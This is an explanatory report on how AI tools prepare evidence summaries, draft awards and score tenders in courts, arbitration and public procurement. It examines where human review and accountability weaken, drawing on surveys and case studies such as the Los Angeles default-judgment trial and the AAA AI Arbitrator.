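# Human judgement over AI-assisted decisions in adjudication and procurement, and who answers for them

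## What does it mean for a professional to keep the decision when AI prepares it?

Judges, arbitrators and public purchasing officials make decisions that bind other people, and the law expects a particular person or office to make them. Much of the work behind these decisions is reading. Parties to a lawsuit often file more than one judge can comfortably read, and bids for a public contract run to hundreds of pages. Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can now do much of this work, including finding the relevant documents, condensing, comparing and scoring them, and drafting an explanation of the result. The usual safeguard, called a human in the loop, is a person who must review the AI output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. That person still signs the decision, but how much of it is theirs depends on what the AI produced beforehand and what they did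 with it.

### Who does what

In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital opened two years late, and the contractor and the owner blame each other. The judge has 9,000 pages of contracts, site diaries, emails and expert reports. The parties chose what to file, and each argues for its own reading. A law clerk (a junior lawyer who works for the judge) sorts the file and perhaps writes a memo on the main issues. In arbitration, where the parties pay for a private tribunal, a tribunal secretary may do this. The judge hears the witnesses, decides whom to believe and applies the contract. In the UK, the dispute could instead go to construction adjudication, a statutory process in which one adjudicator normally has 28 days to reach a decision that binds the parties until a court or arbitrator revisits it.

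A city that wants to buy ten years of waste collection might receive bids from five firms, each 300 pages long. Tender evaluation means judging those bids against criteria the city published in advance. Several evaluators, usually officials who know the subject, score each bid. A chair runs the panel, checks that everyone applies the criteria in the same way and, in many systems, helps evaluators who gave different scores agree on one. The award authority, a senior official or committee with the power to commit the money, then accepts or refuses the panel's recommendation.

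Both settings separated preparation from decision long before AI. The law allows a great deal of help with preparation but is strict about the decision. Under section 26(1) of England's Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitrator's authority is personal. The statute on construction adjudication has no such clause, but *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) notes that an English court reached a similar conclusion in 2017, when it held that an adjudicator's services "cannot be performed by someone else". In expert determination, a looser contractual process, the parties may instead appoint a whole accountancy firm.

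Part of the reason is that the parties, or the state, chose this person's judgement, and could check the person for conflicts of interest and object. Meliniotis also argues that because the state compels the loser to pay when a court enforces an award, the loser is entitled to a decision that a human being will answer for. The same idea applies in purchasing, although there the power belongs more to an office than to an individual. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation has long allowed the official who selects the winner to use reports that others wrote, provided the choice represents the official's own independent judgement.

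### From finding documents to drafting reasons

The tasks that AI can take over range from light to heavy. The right-hand column of the table shows what each task settles before the decision-maker, the person with legal authority to decide, starts to think.

| Task | In the hospital dispute | In the waste tender | What it settles early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Search the file for every email about the roof design | Locate each bidder's answer on vehicle emissions | Which pages anyone will look at |
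| Extracting facts | Build a timeline of delay notices | Pull prices, dates and staffing into a grid | Which facts are on the table |
| Summarising | Reduce each side's case to two pages | Reduce each bid to one page | What is central and what is marginal |
| Comparing | Set the two experts' delay analyses side by side | Line the bids up under each criterion | Which differences stand out |
| Scoring | Estimate the damages | Propose a mark for each criterion | The number from which discussion starts |
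| Drafting reasons | Write a first draft of the judgment | Write the justification for each mark | The route from evidence to result |

*Evans v HMRC*, a British tax case of August 2025, is a real example from the middle of the table. Judge McNall disclosed having used AI, mainly to summarise the documents. According to the judge's explanation, quoted by Sinclair in *AI & Dispute Resolution*, the case suited AI because it concerned a discrete point of case management, was decided on written submissions without a hearing, and did not put anyone's honesty or credibility in issue. These conditions matter because a summary loses less when everything relevant is in a few written arguments than when the case depends on how a site manager answered under questioning.

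The American Arbitration Association's "AI Arbitrator" covers nearly every row. It has been available since November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties submit their claims and evidence, and check that the system has summarised them accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues the award. Sinclair notes that the human arbitrator, not the software, is ultimately responsible for it.

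Meliniotis argues that the human role is at risk well before AI reaches the bottom two rows. Summarising a construction dispute involves choosing which delays matter, which notices are central and how to paraphrase each side, so an adjudicator who starts from an AI summary starts with a view of the case that is not their own. With repetition, the adjudicator drifts from author to editor and finally to "mere publisher". Meliniotis would therefore not let AI summarise submissions, and would confine it to clerical work and, at most, help with wording conclusions that the decision-maker has already reached alone.

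That last step is hard to reconcile with what courts already accept, since a clerk's memo also selects and frames material. In a survey comment, one US federal judge worried that even with human staff "I'll gloss over some nuance that I would have caught" by doing the work personally, and that AI multiplies the risk. Meliniotis also offers no evidence that such frames are difficult to dislodge. A later section covers experiments on how strongly AI output sways the people who check it. But the narrower point doesn't depend on psychology, because even the most independent-minded judge cannot weigh a document they never receive.

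In procurement, AI can also shape the decision before any bid exists. The city of Tempe, Arizona, has piloted a tool that generates evaluation criteria and qualification questions for its calls for bids, according to *AI in public procurement* (2026), a round-up by Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works with governments on purchasing. If officials accept a suggested criterion that rewards fleet size, for example, the contest will favour large firms even if a panel scores every page by hand.

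For the *International Arbitration Survey Report 2025* (2025), the law firm White & Case and Queen Mary University of London asked practitioners which uses of AI by arbitrators were appropriate, assuming that the tribunal would oversee the process and review the output. Most approved of using AI to calculate damages and costs (77%), summarise submissions or evidence (66%) and draft the procedural parts of awards (60%). Only 31% approved of using it to assess the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence, and 23% approved of using it to draft the reasoning.

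The top figure, for calculating damages, is odd because damages are what the loser actually pays. Supporters saw the task as mathematical, but every quantum expert (a specialist in valuing claims) the researchers interviewed had profound reservations, saying that nobody can inspect the method or assumptions behind the number. Respondents seem to have sorted tasks by how much discretion they appear to involve, which is a poor guide to how much the tasks affect the result. Some also disagreed with the two-thirds who accept summaries, and one objected that summarising the facts "is part of the cognitive process of decision-making".

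### How a prepared decision goes wrong

Four terms recur in this field. Two describe faults in the AI output and two describe what happens in the reader.

A hallucination is content that an AI model presents as fact although its sources do not support it. A US federal judge told researchers of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who had never testified. An omission error is a relevant fact or argument that the output leaves out: the summary of a waste bid is accurate line by line, but it skips the annex in which the firm excludes collections on public holidays. (Researchers who study pilots and other operators use the same phrase for the person's lapse, when someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.)

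Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and to discount, or never look for, evidence against it. For example, a judge who finds the AI timeline clear and convincing might not open the one site diary that contradicts it. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure, score or draft on a later judgement. For example, an evaluator who would have given a bid 5 out of 10 might give it 7 after seeing the AI's score of 8.

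The two faults in the output need different checks. A reviewer can catch a hallucination, such as an invented witness, by tracing each statement back to the page it supposedly came from. This will not reveal an omission, because the summary contains nothing to trace. To find one, the reviewer has to read the record itself, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

### Four meanings of accountability

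Institutions that adopt these tools usually promise that a human remains accountable. "Accountable" can mean at least four things, and a person can be accountable in some of these senses but not in others.

Keeping a decision can involve four things. The first is the authority to make it binding. The second is the duty to give reasons for it. The third is openness to correction through an appeal, a fresh hearing or a bidder's challenge. The fourth is exposure to consequences, such as paying damages or facing discipline from an employer or professional body.

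English arbitration already separates the authority to decide from the duty to explain. Parties may agree that an arbitrator need not give reasons, and courts will generally still enforce the award. Judges, arbitrators and adjudicators also almost never pay damages for a bad decision. Meliniotis traces the justification for this immunity to an English case of 1827, which held that it serves the public because it leaves judges "free in thought and independent in judgment". Meliniotis sees the signature as what remains without liability, because whoever puts their name and credentials on an award undertakes to answer for it professionally.

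An automated decision may get no human review until someone challenges it. In England's online system for small money claims, an algorithm sets the instalments when a defendant admits a debt and asks for time to pay. A party who dislikes the result can ask a judge to reconsider it, and that judge may be the first person to look at the case.

Tender panels divide the four parts of accountability differently again. Evaluators judge the bids but cannot award the contract, while the award authority can award it but may never have opened a bid. A losing bidder normally challenges the public body, so individual evaluators answer mostly to their employer. If an AI score was wrong, each of these people can truthfully say that part of the accountability belongs to somebody else. "The human is accountable" can therefore be true only in the sense that a person signed the decision. The later section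 on responsibility considers whether anyone is then to blame.

### How many professionals use AI

The best figures concern US federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges between 2 and 19 December 2025, and 112 responded. Of those 112, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, 22.4% used one daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any. Legal research products were the most popular; 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research tools, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

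The share of responding judges who use AI is either 61.6% or about half, depending on the survey question. When asked what they used AI for, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 who had just reported using one of the tools. Most of those 15 were rare or monthly users, so the most likely explanation is that they did not count an occasional search.

The judges mainly used AI for lighter tasks, most often legal research (30.0%) and then reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 4.5% used it to "inform decisions", and 1.8% to draft documents that they file in cases. Another 1.8%, or two of the 110 judges, said they used it to "make decisions".

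The survey has other limitations. Its margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which does not account for the 78% who did not reply and may differ from those who did. Only six appeals judges answered. The survey did not define "AI", and it excluded state judges, who are the great majority of US judges. Judges also answered on behalf of their staff, and some admitted that they did not know what their clerks did. This matters for who prepares the decision, because judges reported more AI use by others in chambers than by themselves (39.8% for legal research). About a quarter had no official policy on AI use. The fieldwork is now a year old, and use has probably grown since.

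The closest equivalent figures for arbitrators are older and lower. In late 2024, Katz and Gough surveyed 219 members of the National Academy of Arbitrators, who mostly hear workplace disputes (*Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators*, 2025). On one question, 13% said they had used generative AI in their work as neutrals, and on a differently worded question, 17% did. Among the users, 46% had searched documents with it, 33% had summarised briefs or case law, and 4% had drafted actual decisions. These percentages fit a group of 24 users, so the 4% would be one arbitrator. An informal poll of 15 arbitrators in Southern California, reported in the Daily Journal's *Reports of my depth are greatly exaggerated*, found similar results.

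In the White & Case survey, a far higher share of respondents, 64%, had used AI for factual or legal research in the previous five years. That figure covers more than arbitrators. According to *The 2025 International Arbitration Survey* (2025), a summary of the results, 35% of respondents were counsel, 17% were arbitrators and 14% were both. Of all respondents, 71% had never used AI to evaluate legal arguments, the use closest to deciding.

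The data are weakest for public purchasing. *The State of the Public Procurement Profession* (2026), from NIGP, the main US professional body for public buyers, cites a finding that 15–21% of US states use AI for drafting bid documents, detecting fraud or analysing data. The figure counts states regardless of how many of their officials use AI, and it leaves out the scoring of proposals. NIGP describes tools that score proposals, and also reports that officials in North Carolina insist that AI must not make final selections.

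The Open Contracting Partnership's list of 37 government uses of AI is consistent with this. Nearly all of them classify spending, answer queries, draft documents or look for fraud, and only one, at South Africa's National Treasury, clearly scores suppliers for contract awards. A survey by the NIGP Business Council asks individual public buyers whether they use AI to evaluate proposals. Until there are results, nobody can say how many of the people who score bids see an AI's score as they do so.

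## How is AI used to work through a large body of evidence?

Software that prepares a case from a large record works in steps. It turns scanned pages into text, splits the text into pieces, finds the pieces relevant to a question and copies out the facts. From those facts it can build a chronology, a list of issues, a summary and finally a draft decision, which a person edits. Most steps use the previous step's output rather than the original documents, so a page lost early is missing from everything that follows.

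The best-documented example comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a creditor sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, the court can enter a default judgment, which lets the creditor collect without a trial, sometimes out of the defendant's wages. Many of these creditors are debt buyers, companies that purchase old debts from lenders. California law requires them to file specific evidence even when nobody contests the claim. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Default Assistant, a tool that a Stanford team built with the court's judges and attorneys to check that evidence.

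The court's staff review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. A file averages about 55 pages, and a research attorney has roughly four minutes to check it against more than a dozen requirements. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so usually nobody on the other side points out a flaw.

### From a scanned page to a cited fact

Some of the Los Angeles files contain digital text, and others are images of paper documents that optical character recognition (OCR) converts to text. The Stanford team compared several OCR products and chose one from Microsoft that keeps tables intact, which matters because a bank statement is hard to interpret without its columns. The typical error is a misread digit. If OCR reads the year of a last payment as 2019 instead of 2018, a claim filed too late can appear to be on time, and someone who reads only the output has no reason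 to suspect the date.

Next the software splits the text into chunks, because later steps search the file piece by piece. The Stanford team split at page boundaries to keep headings and footnotes with their tables. Any split can still separate text that belongs together. In the hospital dispute from the last section, a clause might give the contractor extra time, while a proviso on the next page withdraws it if the contractor's notice was late. If the software passes on only the first page, the output will be wrong, though clear and well sourced, and a reader could not tell without checking the next page of the contract itself.

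Retrieval determines which pages the model sees. The software converts each page into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and returns the pages whose numbers are closest. The Default Assistant retrieves four or ten pages, depending on the requirement, so the model usually sees less than a fifth of the file for any one question. Worledge and colleagues report that retrieval rarely missed a relevant page in the 20 cases they used for development, but those files are short and standardised, and the team knew what to look for. In the hospital dispute, ten pages would be about 0.1 per cent of the 9,000. A foreman's email that reads "couldn't get on the roof again" may rank below a hundred others that use the word "delay", and nothing in the output would show that it exists.

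The model could invent something during extraction, and the Default Assistant has an unusually strict procedure for this step. The model (GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken) first copies out the quotations and tables it needs. The software then looks for each of them in the file, discards any it cannot find and replaces the rest with text taken directly from the file. The model then writes its answer, which states whether the case satisfies the requirement and gives a short explanation with numbered citations. Clicking a citation opens the original page, usually with the passage highlighted.

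An invented quotation is unlikely to get through this check, but a genuine quotation that doesn't support the conclusion can, such as a payment date from a different account. A careful reader is more likely to catch this error than any of the earlier ones, because the quotation and the conclusion are side by side on the screen.

### How well the Los Angeles tool worked

Before testing the tool, the team had law students, trained by a lawyer, re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. Three students judged each case independently, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. In 4% of the cases the court should not have entered judgment at all, for instance because the creditor had sued after the four-year time limit. It should have awarded less in 10% and sent the papers back for correction in 32%.

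Worledge and colleagues estimate from this that Los Angeles may produce over a thousand wrongful debt judgments a year (4% of 30,000 is 1,200). But the 4% rests on only seven or eight cases out of 188, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

The team then recruited 66 other law students and gave them 80 minutes of training that a court attorney helped design. It randomly assigned the students to work with or without the Default Assistant. Both groups had the same files, the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (the 6.0% in the study's summary is the relative gain) and 26% faster.

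The table shows the results by requirement. The last two columns give the number of reviews in which the case had a defect and the student rejected it, calculated from the published rates.

| Requirement | Students alone | Tool alone | Students with tool | Defects caught alone | Defects caught with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
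| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Contract or statement attached | 95% | 96% | 98% | none present | none present |
| Sworn declaration attached | 97% | 98% | 99% | none present | none present |

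The accuracy gains are largest, and statistically significant, in the first three rows. These requirements involve searching several pages for one fact, which is slow to find but quick to confirm with a citation.

The tool helped less with catching defects. Most of the improvement came from students with the tool accepting more valid cases, roughly 17 more than students alone. Each group did 204 reviews, and 11 of these involved a case in the most serious category, where the court should have refused judgment outright. Students alone let three of the 11 through, and students with the tool let two through. The only big rise in defects caught was for mismatched amounts, and Worledge and colleagues caution that it reflects just one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same ones.

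This matters because the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. A false alarm delays a company that buys debts, while a missed defect can cost somebody part of their wages for a debt that the company could not prove. The court itself had made the second kind of mistake. It had granted all 92 requests for judgment that the team sampled, including six that it should have refused. The trial gives good evidence that the tool saves time and reduces false alarms, but weak evidence that it finds more bad claims.

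Worledge and colleagues reasonably reply that their students without the tool were an unusually strong comparison group. Those students caught eight of the 11 worst cases with only a checklist and ten minutes, and the court's attorneys have neither. With four minutes and no checklist, unaided reviewers would probably miss more, and the tool might then help more. But the students' result also suggests that a checklist and more time could deliver much of the benefit without AI. The trial had no group that could settle this.

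The time saving may not carry over to the court either. At the speeds in the trial, students with the tool needed a little over four minutes per case, about what the court's attorneys already spend. But the attorneys are more practised and might also get faster with the tool.

Students rejected most of the tool's incorrect recommendations. On several requirements, though, students without the tool judged those same cases correctly more often, so the wrong advice did mislead some people. The tool's correct advice helped students more often than its wrong advice misled them. On six of the seven requirements, students with the tool scored higher than the tool alone, although the differences are too small to rule out chance.

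To test for bias, the team swapped defendants' names for names that suggest a different race or gender. The tool's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The team did not vary addresses, which in Los Angeles are also a strong clue to a person's background.

Some of the differences in the table are close to the limit of what the study could measure. Before the majority vote, pairs of annotators agreed between 88% and 97% of the time on the requirements where defects turned up, so a tool that scores 94% against their verdicts is about as consistent with them as they were with one another. The trial also lasted only one four-hour session, too short to show whether reviewers become more trusting after hundreds of correct recommendations. The team plans to examine that in a year-long study with the court.

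### From facts to a draft decision

The Default Assistant only makes a recommendation on each requirement. In a contested case, the software can go further, and the work becomes more like judging than checking.

A chronology sorts extracted events by date. Its typical error is to present an allegation as an event. For example, the entry "Contractor gave notice, 3 March" may record something the contractor claims and the owner denies. This error is harder to spot than a date out of order because the entry looks like all the others. To catch it, the reader needs a citation to the source and has to notice that the source is the contractor's own statement.

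The list of issues determines which questions the decision will answer. Suppose the contractor argues that its notice was on time or, if it was late, that the owner had agreed to ignore the deadline. If the list includes only the first argument, the analysis will leave out the second. A judge who sees only the list can't tell that an issue is missing, although the contractor's lawyer would notice at once.

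AI summaries drop hedges. An expert's statement that a leak "may have contributed" to a delay becomes a statement that the leak caused it. Readers can catch this if each sentence has a citation and they check it, but few will check a sentence that seems unremarkable.

Some errors in a draft decision are easier to see, because a trained reader can often find a gap in the argument without opening the file. But the reader cannot tell from the draft alone whether a different selection of the evidence would have supported the opposite result equally well.

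The human edit comes last, and it leaves omissions in place unless the editor goes back to the record. Nobody can tell from the signed decision whether the signer spent two days on it or twenty minutes.

### The AI Arbitrator from opt-in to signature

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which handles two-party disputes on documents alone, covers all of these later steps. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and refined it with help from arbitrators and construction lawyers.

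To use the American Arbitration Association's AI-led arbitration, a claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers both the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If they refuse, and the contract calls for the association's arbitration, the case goes through the ordinary process. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), parties who agree consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision in the case" for the human arbitrator to review. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page, written for prospective users, describes a tool that "does not make case decisions on its own". Both statements can be true, but the rules give a better idea of what the arbitrator receives, which is a case with a proposed result and reasons.

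Each side uploads its argument, exhibits and legal authorities to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator. The software writes a description of each, which that side can correct. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, a conversation the association published, its executives sum up this step as the question "Did I get it right?" The software then writes a fuller account of the dispute, with a timeline, both sides' positions and the key issues. The parties can comment on this account, and the human arbitrator sees their comments.

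The parties' review of the summary is the most valuable safeguard in the process, because they know their own files better than any arbitrator will. A contractor will notice if the summary omits its second argument about the deadline. The association's president, Bridget McCormack, also cites research showing that people accept outcomes more readily when they feel heard, and a good summary can make a party feel heard however the case is decided.

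After that, the parties see nothing until the award is issued. The arbitrator reviews the software's summary of the key issues, the software analyses those issues, the arbitrator comments on the analysis, and the software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

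Once the final award is out, either party can ask for corrections, but only to clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The rules do not let the arbitrator reconsider the decision. So if an argument appears in the summary but is missing from the analysis, the party who made it finds out from the final award, when the arbitrator can no longer correct the omission. A later section covers what a court might do at that point.

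It is unclear how thoroughly the arbitrator must review the submissions and the draft. In Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a lawyer objected that the association had published no firm guidance on this. The rules that took effect in February 2026 don't provide any either. They let the arbitrator rewrite everything but don't specify what the arbitrator must read first.

The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* for July 2026 are a rare record of how such a system fails in practice. The update fixed a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the award amounts before completing the required feedback on the key issues, and another that had let the software use unfinished analysis of an issue. The built-in assistant had also sometimes given the same answer about different documents. The notes do not mention any award that went wrong as a result.

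Some faults remained unresolved. The case overview could wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement, and the case summary could fail to appear. The association asked affected users to get in touch so that it could confirm that the arbitrator had everything. The false notice is the more dangerous fault, because an arbitrator who believes it has no reason to look for the statement, whereas a missing summary is obvious.

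The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and awards 20–25% sooner. These are its own figures, and it does not say how many cases they are based on. Nearly the same figures appear in its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, dated 13 October 2025, three weeks before the tool opened to the public. That document attributes them to "early testing", so they seem to have come originally from tests rather than real disputes.

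The modest time saving is still plausible. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the response, the three rounds of submissions and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the parties' comment period. The parties' writing takes up 40 of those days, which faster drafting of the award cannot shorten. Knowing how often arbitrators change the result the software proposes would be more useful than either number.

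When the tool came out, the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) thought it was unclear whether parties would trust it enough to use it for other kinds of dispute. The American Arbitration Association has since opened it to commercial cases, though that reflects the association's confidence more than the parties'. As of July 2026, the tool handled only claims for money and could not issue binding awards in California. In March 2026 the association also launched a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party run its dispute through the same analysis and get a non-binding prediction before filing (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

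ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, launched aiADR in August for disputes over small sums. It tells customers that the AI makes the legal and factual findings and "reaches a decision", after which a human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound. The sequence is much the same as in the American tool, but ADR Chambers describes the human as checking a decision that already exists.

### What source references cannot reveal

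An omission leaves a reader no citation to follow, but some designs deal with this better than others.

One approach is to have the tool look for specific evidence. The Default Assistant works through a fixed list of requirements and flags the case if it finds too little evidence for any of them. If it misses a page, it therefore tends to raise a false alarm that sends a person to the file, whereas an ordinary summary would leave the page out without warning. This works for evidence that somebody knew to expect, but not for evidence that contradicts it. If one exhibit confirms the debtor's address and retrieval misses another that gives a different address, the tool will cite the first accurately and pass the case.

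Another approach is to highlight the important passages and leave the document whole. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and others, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, while summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. This is probably because readers can still see the text between the highlights, whereas with only a summary they must either trust it or go back to the original.

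Measuring omissions takes a long time because somebody has to read the whole record to know what a summary should have contained. In Los Angeles, three annotators read each 55-page file, spending about 14 minutes each. At that pace, checking the summaries of the hospital dispute's 9,000 pages would take one reader 38 hours, and three readers a combined total of about three working weeks. The annotators also had a fixed list of things to find, which the judge in a contested case does not have. An error rate based only on the sentences in a summary does not count omissions.

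People who already know the file can sometimes catch errors in an AI summary. Parties to an AI-led arbitration can read the account of their own case and object, but a defendant who never responded to a debt claim cannot. Asylum claims are a harder example. The UK Home Office has piloted AI tools that summarise asylum interviews and search country information for the officials who decide claims. Much can depend on one remark, such as a passing mention of an arrest thirty pages into the transcript. If the summary omits it, either the official has to read the transcript to find it, or the applicant has to see the summary before the decision and point out the omission.

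## How is AI used to evaluate tenders?

Software can do more of the work in a tender than in a contested lawsuit, because the buyer publishes the criteria and their weights before any bids arrive, whereas a judge has to work out from the file which questions matter. Some steps in a tender suit software much better than others.

### An ordinary evaluation

In the UK, for example, buyers look for the "most advantageous tender", which may not be the cheapest. According to *Assessing Competitive Tenders*, the government's guidance on the Procurement Act 2023, they have wide discretion over the criteria as long as these relate to the subject of the contract. A city buying waste collection might give 50% of the marks for the service plan, 20% for vehicle emissions and 30% for price.

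The panel first checks compliance, for example whether each firm signed the forms and holds the necessary licences. A bid that fails is excluded, however good it is. Evaluators then score the remaining bids separately and write down their reasons. The UK Government's *Evaluation stage*, an official list of tasks, also includes checking evaluators for conflicts of interest and asking bidders to clarify their answers. The panel then meets to agree on its scores, and evaluators can tell each other about problems they noticed.

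Bids are normally scored on price by a formula. A common formula gives full marks to the cheapest bid and marks the others in proportion, which the UK Government warns can harm value for money. One unrealistically low bid with no chance of winning lowers every other bid's price score, which can change the order of the serious bids. A computer will apply the formula correctly, but that does not prevent this problem. The buyer then combines the quality and price scores, and the award authority approves the winner and gives reasons.

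### What one wrong score does

The combined score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Each s is the bid's score on one criterion, each w is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The table applies the formula to two invented bids for the waste contract, with scores out of 10. The last two columns each show Bid B with one wrong AI score, first on the service plan and then on emissions.

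| Criterion | Weight | Bid A | Bid B, correct | Bid B, service plan wrong | Bid B, emissions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service plan | 0.5 | 8 | 6 | **8** | 6 |
| Vehicle emissions | 0.2 | 6 | 7 | 7 | **9** |
| Price | 0.3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 1.0 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

Bid A should win by 0.5. Suppose the AI misses the annex in which Bid B excludes collections on public holidays, and so gives Bid B's service plan an 8 instead of a 6. Bid B then wins. If the AI instead makes a two-point mistake on emissions, Bid A still wins, by 0.1.

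An error of e points on a criterion with weight w changes a bid's total by w × e, which changes the winner only if it is more than the gap between the bids. To change the winner here, the AI would have to overrate Bid B by more than one point on the service plan, or by more than 2.5 points on emissions. If the AI overrates both bids by the same amount, the order stays the same.

The reviewer cannot do this calculation in advance because they don't have the correct scores. With the first error, the screen shows Bid B ahead by 0.5, which looks no more suspicious than Bid A ahead by 0.5. But the weights are public, so a reviewer with only an hour should spend most of it on the service plans.

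### AI before the bids arrive

Some of the most ambitious projects deal with the buyer's own documents. India's government plans a platform that would draft tender documents. An official would enter what the project needs, and the platform would return a draft with suggested clauses, eligibility conditions and evaluation criteria. The Free Press Journal reports that five companies have passed the initial checks in the competition to build it. The National e-Governance Division, the government body running the project, aims to cut preparation time by up to 80%.

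The division describes the platform as decision support, and officials will remain responsible for reviewing and approving everything it produces. How meaningful that review is will depend on the platform's design. If officials have to accept, modify or reject each suggestion and the platform logs each choice, an auditor can later see that somebody accepted 200 suggestions in ten minutes. An auditor could not see this if officials approved the whole draft with a single button.

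Latvia has tested a tool that checks tender documents officials have written. The Central Finance and Contracting Agency, which supervises EU-funded projects, reviews whether such documents comply with procurement law, for example whether a condition unfairly restricts competition. One review often takes two specialists several days. Researchers at the University of Latvia built the prototype, which is meant to do the first round of review and does not score bids.

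The agency's director said that the system could handle about 70% of the review questions at the initial stage, according to ECM Connection's *Latvian Scientists Create A Tool For More Efficient Public Procurement Evaluation* (2026). The underlying test results suggest that it is less useful than a tool that settles most questions and leaves the rest to specialists. *Procurement Validation Dataset* (Deksne, Skadiņš and colleagues, 2025) describes 30 past procurements, each with 168 legal questions answered by the agency's own experts. The researchers set aside 20 of the procurements for testing. The prototype was about 71% accurate overall and about 78% accurate on yes-or-no questions, according to the Latvian Council of Science's official evaluation of the project, *Valsts pētījumu programmas Mākslīgā intelekta metožu piemērotības analīze Eiropas Savienības fondu projektu jomā* (2025).

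The two figures are so close that they probably come from the same test, but they mean different things. If the specialists knew which 70% of the questions the tool could answer reliably, they could skip those. But if it answers all 168 and gets 71% right, about 49 answers per procurement are wrong, and the specialists have to recheck every answer to find them. The foreign experts who reviewed the project for the Council of Science thought this accuracy was acceptable for a prototype but too low for real use. They noted that the tool did well on simple queries but had trouble with double negatives and incomplete information, which are common in legal documents. Newer models would probably do better.

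How a tool feeds documents to the model also matters. Araujo, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this on 50 official tender notices and 736 individual checks, and none was best throughout.

### Checking rules and judging quality

Anyone can verify a compliance check, such as whether a licence has expired, by looking at the date. Whether a service plan deserves a 6 or an 8 is a matter of judgement, so the "accuracy" of an AI quality score can only mean agreement with people. A wrong quality score changes the bid's total by the error times the criterion's weight, whereas a wrong compliance check removes the bid altogether.

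Many checks fall in between. *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding* (Almeida, 2026) calls these "interpretative compliance" and distinguishes them from formal eligibility checks, such as deadlines and tax certificates, where AI clearly helps. In the waste tender, the panel might have to decide whether three years of clearing parks counts as "similar experience". That takes judgement, even though it looks like a box to tick, and a firm's place in the competition can depend on the answer.

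The housing and construction bureau of Changzhou, a city in eastern China, mostly automates formal checks. Its notice on assisted bid evaluation, *关于在我市房屋建筑和市政基础设施工程招标投标领域推行应用智能辅助评标的通知* (2024), lists 16 automated items for construction tenders, most of them checks such as whether the firm's safety permit is still valid and whether the price in the bid letter equals the sum of the price list. The system also calculates the price score and looks up the firm's credit score. Where the buyer also weighs quality, it may use the system only for the preliminary stages.

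Buyers in Changzhou can choose whether to use the system, but those who do must accept its results. The evaluation committee then checks the proposed winners' certificates against the data, and any firm that fails is replaced by the next in line. The committee also re-examines up to ten randomly chosen bids. If it disagrees with the system, the committee's finding formally overrides the system's, but the winners do not change.

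The random check also misses any firm that the software wrongly rejected, because the system draws the ten from the valid bids. If the rejection came from a mistake in the firm's own database entry, the firm bears the consequences, and the buyer may dismiss its complaint. That is defensible when the firm forgot to update an expired permit. But rejected bidders have the most reason to want a human review, and this check doesn't give them one.

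### When the AI scores first

Hefei, the capital of neighbouring Anhui province, has gone further and let AI score bids. The first case, in March 2025, was a contract to replace lifts in a housing estate. According to unwire.hk's *中國積極以 AI 幫手抓貪官 多省市用 AI 翻查多年工程舊賬* (2026), the model scored the bids and wrote a report, and five human reviewers then checked it and adopted every score. The evaluation took 15 minutes with AI, compared with the usual time of about three and a half hours.

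According to People's Daily Online's *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province*, the system took 15 minutes to produce its report. The account on unwire.hk suggests that the whole evaluation took 15 minutes. If so, five people checked all the scores in less time than it takes to read one bid properly.

The reviewers may have agreed with the AI because its scores were excellent or because they did not look very hard. To tell these apart, some reviewers would have to score the bids before seeing the AI's marks. The same problem affects the larger figure that People's Daily Online reports, that experts unanimously adopted the AI's findings in 91.17% of 657 projects. The remaining 58 or so projects would be more informative, because they might show what kind of mistake the system makes. In May 2025 China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission,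 declared that Anhui's AI evaluation had reached the level of seasoned experts, but adoption rates cannot establish that.

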